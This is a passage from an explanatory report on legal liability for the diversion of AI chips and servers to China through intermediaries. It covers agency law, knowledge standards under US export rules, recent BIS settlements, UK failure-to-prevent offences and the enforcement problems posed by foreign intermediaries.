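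Congress is currently the main outside check. Democrats are examining Nvidia's influence on the Commerce inquiry, and Lutnick has agreed to testify, though no date has been set. Representative Gregory Meeks said the White House had told Teter to be "thoughtful" in his testimony, which Meeks took as an attempt to influence it, according to Engadget's *US lawmakers say NVIDIA lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang's testimony*.

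### What is still not established

Nobody has yet shown publicly that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The strongest physical lead is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. The Taiwanese company Gigabyte, which made the rack, traced the serial numbers to a sample it had shipped legally to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Financing documents link the rack to a facility associated with Alice Huang. Gigabyte has not named the customer, so the rack's link to Megaspeed still depends on Huang, who officially left the company in August 2025.

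Malaysia's prime minister has said there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left the country, but customs officers are still checking. This may be difficult because importing AI chips into Malaysia requires no permit, and exporting them has required one only since July 2025. The trade minister has asked Nvidia to share its list of Malaysian buyers, which officials would need in order to know what to look for.

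A full count would narrow the question quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to take an inventory of its processors but has not said how many it owns. Investigators should visit every data centre and warehouse on the same day, because otherwise someone could move the same boxes to the next site to be counted again. They should also agree in advance how many missing chips are too many. Teter told the committee that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty of these chips would fill most of a rack like the one in Shanghai, which is more than the few spare parts that go astray in any large operation.

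## Deciding who is legally responsible

Once investigators establish that someone diverted chips, they must determine who is legally responsible. That depends on whether the intermediary was acting for someone else, what each party knew and did, and whether anyone broke the law deliberately. Agency law matters most when a supplier sues over a contract or a false statement. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can make a company liable for a diversion even if the intermediary was not legally its agent.

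### Whether the intermediary acted for the principal

US courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, under which agency exists when two parties agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under its control. The contract's name for the relationship isn't decisive. A broker who looks for servers on a developer's instructions, and must stop when told to, is probably an agent. A reseller that buys servers in its own name, sets its own price and loses money if nobody buys them usually isn't, even if it had one developer in mind. A developer can therefore be the principal behind a purchase, meaning that the purchase is made for its benefit, without being a principal in agency law.

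An agent has *actual authority* to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. If a developer tells its broker to get servers to Shenzhen and sign whatever the seller asks for, the broker could reasonably think the developer wants it to sign a false certificate. Under *apparent authority*, a developer that introduces a broker as its head of purchasing is bound by the broker's order even if the order exceeds a budget cap the developer set privately.

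*Ratification* means adopting another's act after it has been done. A developer that learns its broker lied to get the servers, and keeps them anyway, may have ratified the deal. Ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts, but a company that goes ahead knowing it lacks them takes the risk of what they turn out to be.

Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. They are mostly not liable for the wrongs of contractors whose methods they don't control, although a principal can be liable for false statements that any agent makes with apparent authority. Companies can commit crimes through their staff, as the US Supreme Court held in *New York Central v. United States* (1909). In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the Ninth Circuit upheld the company's conviction even though the employee had disobeyed explicit instructions,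 so a policy against diversion is not a complete defence.

The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) that a parent company is not liable for a subsidiary's actions merely because it owns the subsidiary. The parent may still be liable for what its own staff did, or if the subsidiary acted as its agent.

### Whose knowledge counts

A company knows things only through people. Under the Restatement, the law *imputes* an agent's knowledge to the principal (treats the principal as knowing it) if the knowledge is material to the agent's duties. The main exception is when the agent acts against the principal, such as by stealing from it.

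Prosecutors allege that Super Micro's co-founder deceived its compliance team. If they prove it, the company could argue that it isn't liable because he was acting against its interests. That argument would be hard to make, because he would also have been winning the company orders worth billions of dollars. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, so no court has had to rule on the question.

As Export Law Blog noted about an earlier case, neither the definition of knowledge in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) nor their list of violations addresses when a company is considered to know something, or whether every employee's knowledge counts as the company's.

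Proving that a company knew something is even harder when no single employee knew all the relevant facts. Suppose a sales manager knows that a data centre's main tenant is a firm called Redwood, and a lawyer in another office knows that a Chinese company owns Redwood. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit let a jury combine what different employees knew, an approach called the *collective knowledge* doctrine. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit refused to use the doctrine to establish that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims, reasoning that pieces of innocent knowledge can't be combined into a guilty state of mind. The doctrine is therefore an uncertain basis for a prosecution, but a company should still keep ownership and tenancy records in the same file so that it can discover such connections.

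Courts usually apply the doctrine of *wilful blindness* to a company that deliberately avoided learning the facts. In the leading case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company bought a French manufacturer's deep fryer, copied it, and hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate action to avoid learning of it. Negligence and recklessness are not enough. It was a civil patent case, but the court drew the test from criminal law, and judges now use it in criminal trials.

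The EAR's definition of knowledge is somewhat wider than the *Global-Tech* standard. Both cover awareness of a high probability, but under the EAR, BIS can infer that awareness from conscious disregard of known facts as well as from wilful avoidance. A seller that reads an email showing that its Thai customer is really in Beijing, and ships anyway, has disregarded a known fact. *Global-Tech* would require a step to avoid learning more, which this seller has not taken.

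Neither test covers a seller who is honest but careless. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to the definition, which would have covered what a sensible exporter should have realised, but the current text has no such standard. For data centres, BIS has since achieved part of the same effect by treating an operator's failure to answer questions about its customers as a red flag.

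BIS was slow to use its full definition of knowledge. A December 2024 Senate report criticised it for never imposing significant penalties on companies that knew of a high probability of a violation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say* (2025). NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes BIS's July 2025 settlement with Cadence as an escalation in the agency's use of the full definition.

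### What the export rules prohibit

The EAR prohibit much more than shipping goods without a licence. The list in BIS's *Part 764* includes:

- causing, aiding, inducing, permitting or approving a violation by someone else (§764.2(b));
- soliciting or attempting a violation, or conspiring to commit one;
- buying, storing, using, financing, forwarding or servicing an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur (§764.2(e));
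- making false statements to the US government, directly or through another person;
- acting with intent to evade the rules.

Under the ban on false statements, a statement remains in effect after someone makes it, and that person must tell BIS immediately on learning of a material change. A reseller that honestly certifies that servers will stay in Malaysia, and later decides to move them, breaks this rule if it does not tell BIS.

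Parties can divide up the work, but under BIS's *§ 758.3 Responsibilities of parties to the transaction*, delegating a task does not in itself relieve anyone of responsibility. Normally the US seller is the exporter and must find out whether it needs a licence. In a *routed export transaction*, the foreign buyer arranges the shipment through its own agent in the United States. The seller is still the exporter unless the buyer agrees in writing to take responsibility for licensing, which makes the buyer's US agent the exporter.

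Even with such a document, the restrictions on end users and end uses still apply to the transaction, and the seller must pass on any information it knows will affect the licensing decision. When the Bureau of Export Administration, BIS's predecessor, wrote these provisions in 2000, it explained that it wanted some party to every transaction to be clearly responsible for licensing. The arrangement achieves that only on paper if the responsible party is a one-person forwarding firm hired by a front company.

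### Penalties with and without fault

BIS can impose civil penalties without proving fault. The D.C. Circuit accepted this under an earlier export statute in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). The maximum penalty for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The Commerce Department set that sum at $374,474 in January 2025 and can adjust it for inflation. BIS can also issue a *denial order*, which bars a company from dealing in items subject to the EAR. For a firm that depends on American chips, a denial order is probably a worse threat than a fine.

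A deceived seller could be liable in principle. If servers sold to a Thai buyer were going to China all along, the sale was legally an export to China, whatever the seller believed. But BIS's guidance lets sellers rely on a customer's statements when there are no red flags, and BIS would be unlikely to penalize a seller that checked properly.

No-fault liability has less effect on rented compute than on exported chips. A direct shipment of a controlled chip to China needs a licence whether or not the shipper knows the rules. The November 2026 rule on remote access requires a licence only from a company with knowledge of the restricted use. A company without that knowledge needs no licence, so BIS has to prove knowledge even in a civil case.

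Violating the export rules is a crime only if the violation is wilful. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court explained that this normally means the person knew the conduct was unlawful, even if they did not know which law it broke. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors often add other charges. Each Super Micro defendant also faces up to five years on a charge of conspiring to smuggle and another five on a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States, according to the Department of Justice. After a conviction, the Commerce Department can bar a person from exporting for up to ten years, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the statute.

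A company that finds a possible violation can reduce its penalty by reporting it to BIS. Senior management must authorise the report, and it must reach BIS before the government learns of the matter from another source and opens an inquiry. The company normally has 180 days from its first notice to submit a full account. BIS treats a deliberate decision not to report a significant violation as an aggravating factor. It can still refer a company to prosecutors even if the company reported itself.

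### Cadence, Applied Materials and Exyte

These settlements concern chip-making equipment and design software rather than AI chips, but each involved other companies or subsidiaries as intermediaries between the respondent and the restricted customer.

**Cadence**, a Californian maker of chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiracy. Its Chinese subsidiary had used an alias to keep selling to China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since February 2015. According to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and the university's real name only in Chinese characters. Employees there, who earned commissions on sales, hid the real customer from the parent company's compliance staff.

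BIS (2025) put the exports at $45.3 million and relied on facts that someone at Cadence could have checked. Equipment sold to the supposedly separate customer was on the university's campus, and the customer and the university shared staff. Cadence eventually froze the account because of this link, then agreed to transfer the contracts to another company with ties to the university. That makes it hard to treat the parent only as a victim of its subsidiary. Cadence agreed to pay $140.6 million after credits between the civil and criminal cases, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025).

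Applied Materials settled in February 2026 over shipments of ion implanters, machines used to make chips, to the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. After BIS restricted sales to SMIC, Applied Materials began building the machines in Massachusetts and sent them to its South Korean subsidiary, which finished and tested them with some help from a local contractor. The company believed this work made them Korean products outside the EAR. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), the company had used a test from customs law that appears nowhere in the EAR.

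BIS accepted that this was a misunderstanding and still imposed the legal maximum of $252.5 million. It also required two audits and imposed a suspended three-year denial order. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their inquiries without action, according to a company statement reported by Reuters and cited by TrendForce. Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* calls the penalty BIS's second-highest in a stand-alone case. The company had applied for more than 1,100 licences and could have asked BIS about its plan before shipping 54 machines, so the maximum seems less harsh, even for a mistake of law.

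Exyte, a German company that builds chip factories, paid a $1.5 million penalty in January 2026. Its Chinese affiliate had arranged for a local distributor to deliver flowmeters and other parts to SMIC's Beijing subsidiary. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company* stresses that distributors unaffiliated with Exyte made the transfers, but BIS charged that the Exyte affiliate had "caused" them. Kharon reports that the affiliate did not realise the EAR applied to transfers between companies inside China.

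| Company | Who came between it and the customer | Value of goods | Amount paid | Paid ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Chinese subsidiary | $45.3 million | $140.6 million | 3.1 |
| Applied Materials | Korean subsidiary and contractor | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 |
| Exyte | Independent distributors | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 0.5 |

People at all three companies knew who the customer was. Applied Materials and Exyte misunderstood the law, and Cadence's compliance staff lacked facts that its sales staff had. None of these cases shows how BIS would treat a company if its intermediary had deceived everyone who worked there.

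With the 5% chance of detection assumed earlier, a fine of twice a transaction's value costs the seller only 10% of that value on average. The risk of prison or a denial order therefore has to deter sellers whose profit margins are above 10%.

### How liability changes along one chain

Suppose a Californian server maker ships 90 servers worth $27 million to a reseller in Singapore under a BIS licence. The reseller has certified that the servers will stay in a Malaysian data centre. A developer in Shenzhen has paid a broker to find it computing power, and the broker deals with the reseller. A month after delivery, the reseller collects the servers and sends them without a licence to a site in Shenzhen, where the developer uses them.

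**The developer ordered the diversion.** It told the broker to get the servers to Shenzhen and arrange whatever paperwork was needed. Those instructions gave the broker actual authority, so the developer could be liable to both the server maker and the US government for the false certificate. BIS could also charge the developer with soliciting and causing the reexport, conspiring, and buying the servers with knowledge of the violation. If the developer knew the shipment was illegal, it also committed a crime.

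**The developer suspected a violation.** The broker offered delivery in Shenzhen at 40% above the usual price. The developer had read that these servers needed a licence, and emailed the broker asking it not to send the supplier's documents. That was a deliberate step to avoid learning the truth, so even the *Global-Tech* test is probably satisfied. Without that email, BIS could still argue conscious disregard in an administrative case, but a criminal case would be much weaker.

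**The developer did not know the servers had been moved.** It rented computing power that it believed was in Malaysia, but the broker and reseller moved the servers to Shenzhen without its authorisation because electricity was cheaper there. BIS could try to argue that the developer's order "caused" the reexport, but the developer had not ordered servers in Shenzhen. Its position changes when it learns where the servers are, because using an item with knowledge of a violation is itself prohibited. It should then stop using them and get legal advice.

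The other parties' liability depends mainly on their own conduct:

| Party | If it knew about the diversion | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | Aiding and conspiring; a crime if wilful | Possibly causing the reexport |
| Reseller | Unlicensed reexport and a false certificate; a crime if wilful | Not realistic, since it sent the servers |
| Data centre | Storing or forwarding with knowledge | Probably nothing for returning a customer's property |
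| Server maker | Exporting with knowledge | Probably nothing, if it met the licence conditions and resolved any red flags |

For the reexport alone, BIS could seek up to twice $27 million, or $54 million, from each party it charges. A reseller with $2 million can't pay that, so an enforcer will look closely at the server maker's file even if the reseller is clearly guiltier.

### Other laws on what intermediaries do

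This problem arose earlier in bribery law, because companies often paid foreign officials through consultants. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) prohibits paying someone while knowing that they will use some of the money to bribe a foreign official. The FCPA has used a high-probability test since 1988, and the EAR since 1996, according to NYU.

Unlike the EAR's definition of knowledge, the FCPA's makes an exception for a person who actually believes that there is no bribe, however suspicious the facts. The exception gives less protection to someone who suspects bribery and deliberately avoids asking. Frederic Bourke, an American investor in a scheme to buy Azerbaijan's state oil company, said he had not known that his partner was bribing officials. A jury heard a recorded call in which he speculated about bribes and convicted him of conspiracy, and an appeals court upheld the conviction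 in 2011.

The United Kingdom has gone further by making it an offence for a company to *fail to prevent* certain crimes. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone who performs services for it pays a bribe to win business for it. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone in management knew. The company can defend itself by proving that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

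A similar offence for fraud came into force on 1 September 2025. It applies to organisations that meet at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. An organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures in place to prevent fraud. A broker who gives a false end-user certificate to obtain servers for a large developer might well commit fraud for the developer's benefit. If that fraud had a sufficient connection to the UK, the developer would have to show what it did to prevent it.

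Applied to chips, this design would stop a developer from escaping liability by keeping its managers ignorant. It would also give a company that made a serious effort a defence, which BIS's no-fault penalties don't offer. But the offence covers only people who perform services for the company. An independent reseller that buys servers and sells them on may be only a customer, which would leave many important supply chains uncovered.

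The offence also doesn't solve the problem of empty companies. In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small London refurbishment firm, of failing to prevent bribery, although the firm had reported the bribery itself. It was dormant by then and had no assets, so the judge imposed no punishment.

### The case for making sellers act as gatekeepers

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman analysed liability for people who don't commit the wrong themselves but can prevent it by withholding their cooperation. An accountant who refuses to sign false accounts is an example. He set four conditions for such liability to make sense, and they fit the chip trade unevenly:

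1. *Ordinary penalties can't deter the wrongdoers.* This is true of front companies and of developers beyond the reach of US courts.
2. *Gatekeepers lack sufficient reason of their own to refuse.* A seller paid for each server has little.
3. *Gatekeepers can stop the wrong whatever the wrongdoer prefers.* Nvidia and a handful of server makers come close, because a buyer has few alternatives. Freight companies don't, since a buyer can simply hire another one.
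4. *The law can get gatekeepers to detect the wrong at reasonable cost.* Before a sale, checking power supply and ownership is cheap relative to the order. Finding out years later who is logged in is not, unless the data centre helps.

Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who decide whom to let in, from "chaperones", who watch over a continuing relationship. A chip seller is mostly a bouncer, and a data-centre operator can be a chaperone. It would make sense to hold the seller responsible for checks before delivery and the operator responsible for later changes of tenant, because the seller can't see what happens after delivery.

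### Over-compliance and cost

The most serious objection to such liability is that sellers will protect themselves by refusing honest customers. A seller that earns $20,000 on a small order and fears a multimillion-dollar penalty has good reason to reject a start-up with a Chinese founder or an office in Malaysia. Banks have similarly turned away charities and money-transfer firms because of money-laundering rules. The customers harmed may never find out why they were refused.

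A rule can reduce this by protecting sellers that complete specified checks and by requiring less for small orders. But sellers may treat the checks as a formality, and a smuggler can split one large order into many small ones. On balance, the protection still seems worthwhile, provided that it lapses when a seller ignores a red flag and that sellers must add up each customer's orders.

Small firms have more reason than large ones to complain about the cost of compliance. If proper compliance takes two employees and $300,000 a year, the money is 3% of revenue for a reseller with $10 million in sales and 0.003% for a company with $10 billion. The UK exempts smaller organisations from its offence of failing to prevent fraud for this reason, but a similar exemption for chip resellers would show smugglers which ones to buy from. Small resellers could instead rely on checks that the manufacturer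 has already made, if the manufacturer shares the results.

Companies also complain that they can't follow rules nobody has explained to them. Official training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen, and pending legislation could raise fines further, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026). Coastal, a California firm that sold cleaning brushes for chip factories to SMIC companies through distributors, had no formal export policies. A senior executive told BIS that the firm hadn't known the sales were prohibited. For a firm like that, a warning and some training might have prevented the violations and cost less than penalizing them afterward.

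Punishing companies that report themselves may also discourage reporting. Exyte disclosed its violations and paid $1.5 million, about 26% of the $5.7 million maximum. If only the fine mattered, a company in its position would report only if it thought the chance of discovery was above about 26%. BIS can encourage reporting by offering a larger discount, or by making clear that companies caught hiding violations will face denial orders.

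### When a state is responsible

A government may be the real customer behind an intermediary. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed its *Articles on State Responsibility*. Article 8 attributes a private person's conduct to a state if the person carried it out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Owning a company or paying for its work is not enough by itself.

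The International Court of Justice applied a strict version of this test in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, but the court did not attribute all their actions to the United States, because it lacked "effective control" of the operations in which they broke the law. The court did hold the United States responsible for its own acts, including arming the contras. In 1999, an international criminal tribunal preferred a looser test of "overall control", but in 2007 the court declined to adopt that test for state responsibility.

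Under other articles, a state is also responsible for what its officials do, even when they exceed their authority, and for conduct that it later adopts as its own. For example, if A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge designs as the head of a government laboratory, Pakistan might be responsible although nobody had given him permission. If he was trading privately, someone would have to prove that Pakistan instructed or controlled him.

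A state is legally responsible only if the conduct attributed to it also breaks one of its international obligations. An FBI official alleged that the Chinese government was the customer for servers in the EarthMade case. Even if prosecutors prove this, buying the servers wouldn't necessarily have broken international law, because US export controls are domestic law. A treaty limiting chip purchases could create an international obligation, but none exists.

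### Foreign intermediaries

The EAR still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States, but American investigators can't arrest anyone in another country without that country's help. Extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both places. A request based on fraud has a better chance than one based on breaking a US licensing rule, because lying to a customs office is usually a crime where the suspect lives and the licensing violation may not be. The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Taiwan. Chang, the Taiwanese defendant in the Super Micro case, was still at large in the most recent reports.

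Evidence in China is also hard to obtain. Chinese law restricts companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without approval. Cadence received only partial credit for cooperation, partly because it did not take the initiative to arrange interviews with some employees in China. A parent company can reduce the problem by keeping copies of its subsidiary's customer records outside China from the start, where local law permits.

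When BIS can't act against an intermediary directly, it can still restrict the intermediary's suppliers. A denial order prohibits anyone from exporting controlled items to the named company, helping it acquire them, or installing or repairing those it already has. The intermediary may ignore the order, but a server maker with business in the United States can't safely do so. The order works while the intermediary needs new hardware or repairs, but does little to a front company that has delivered its last shipment and closed.
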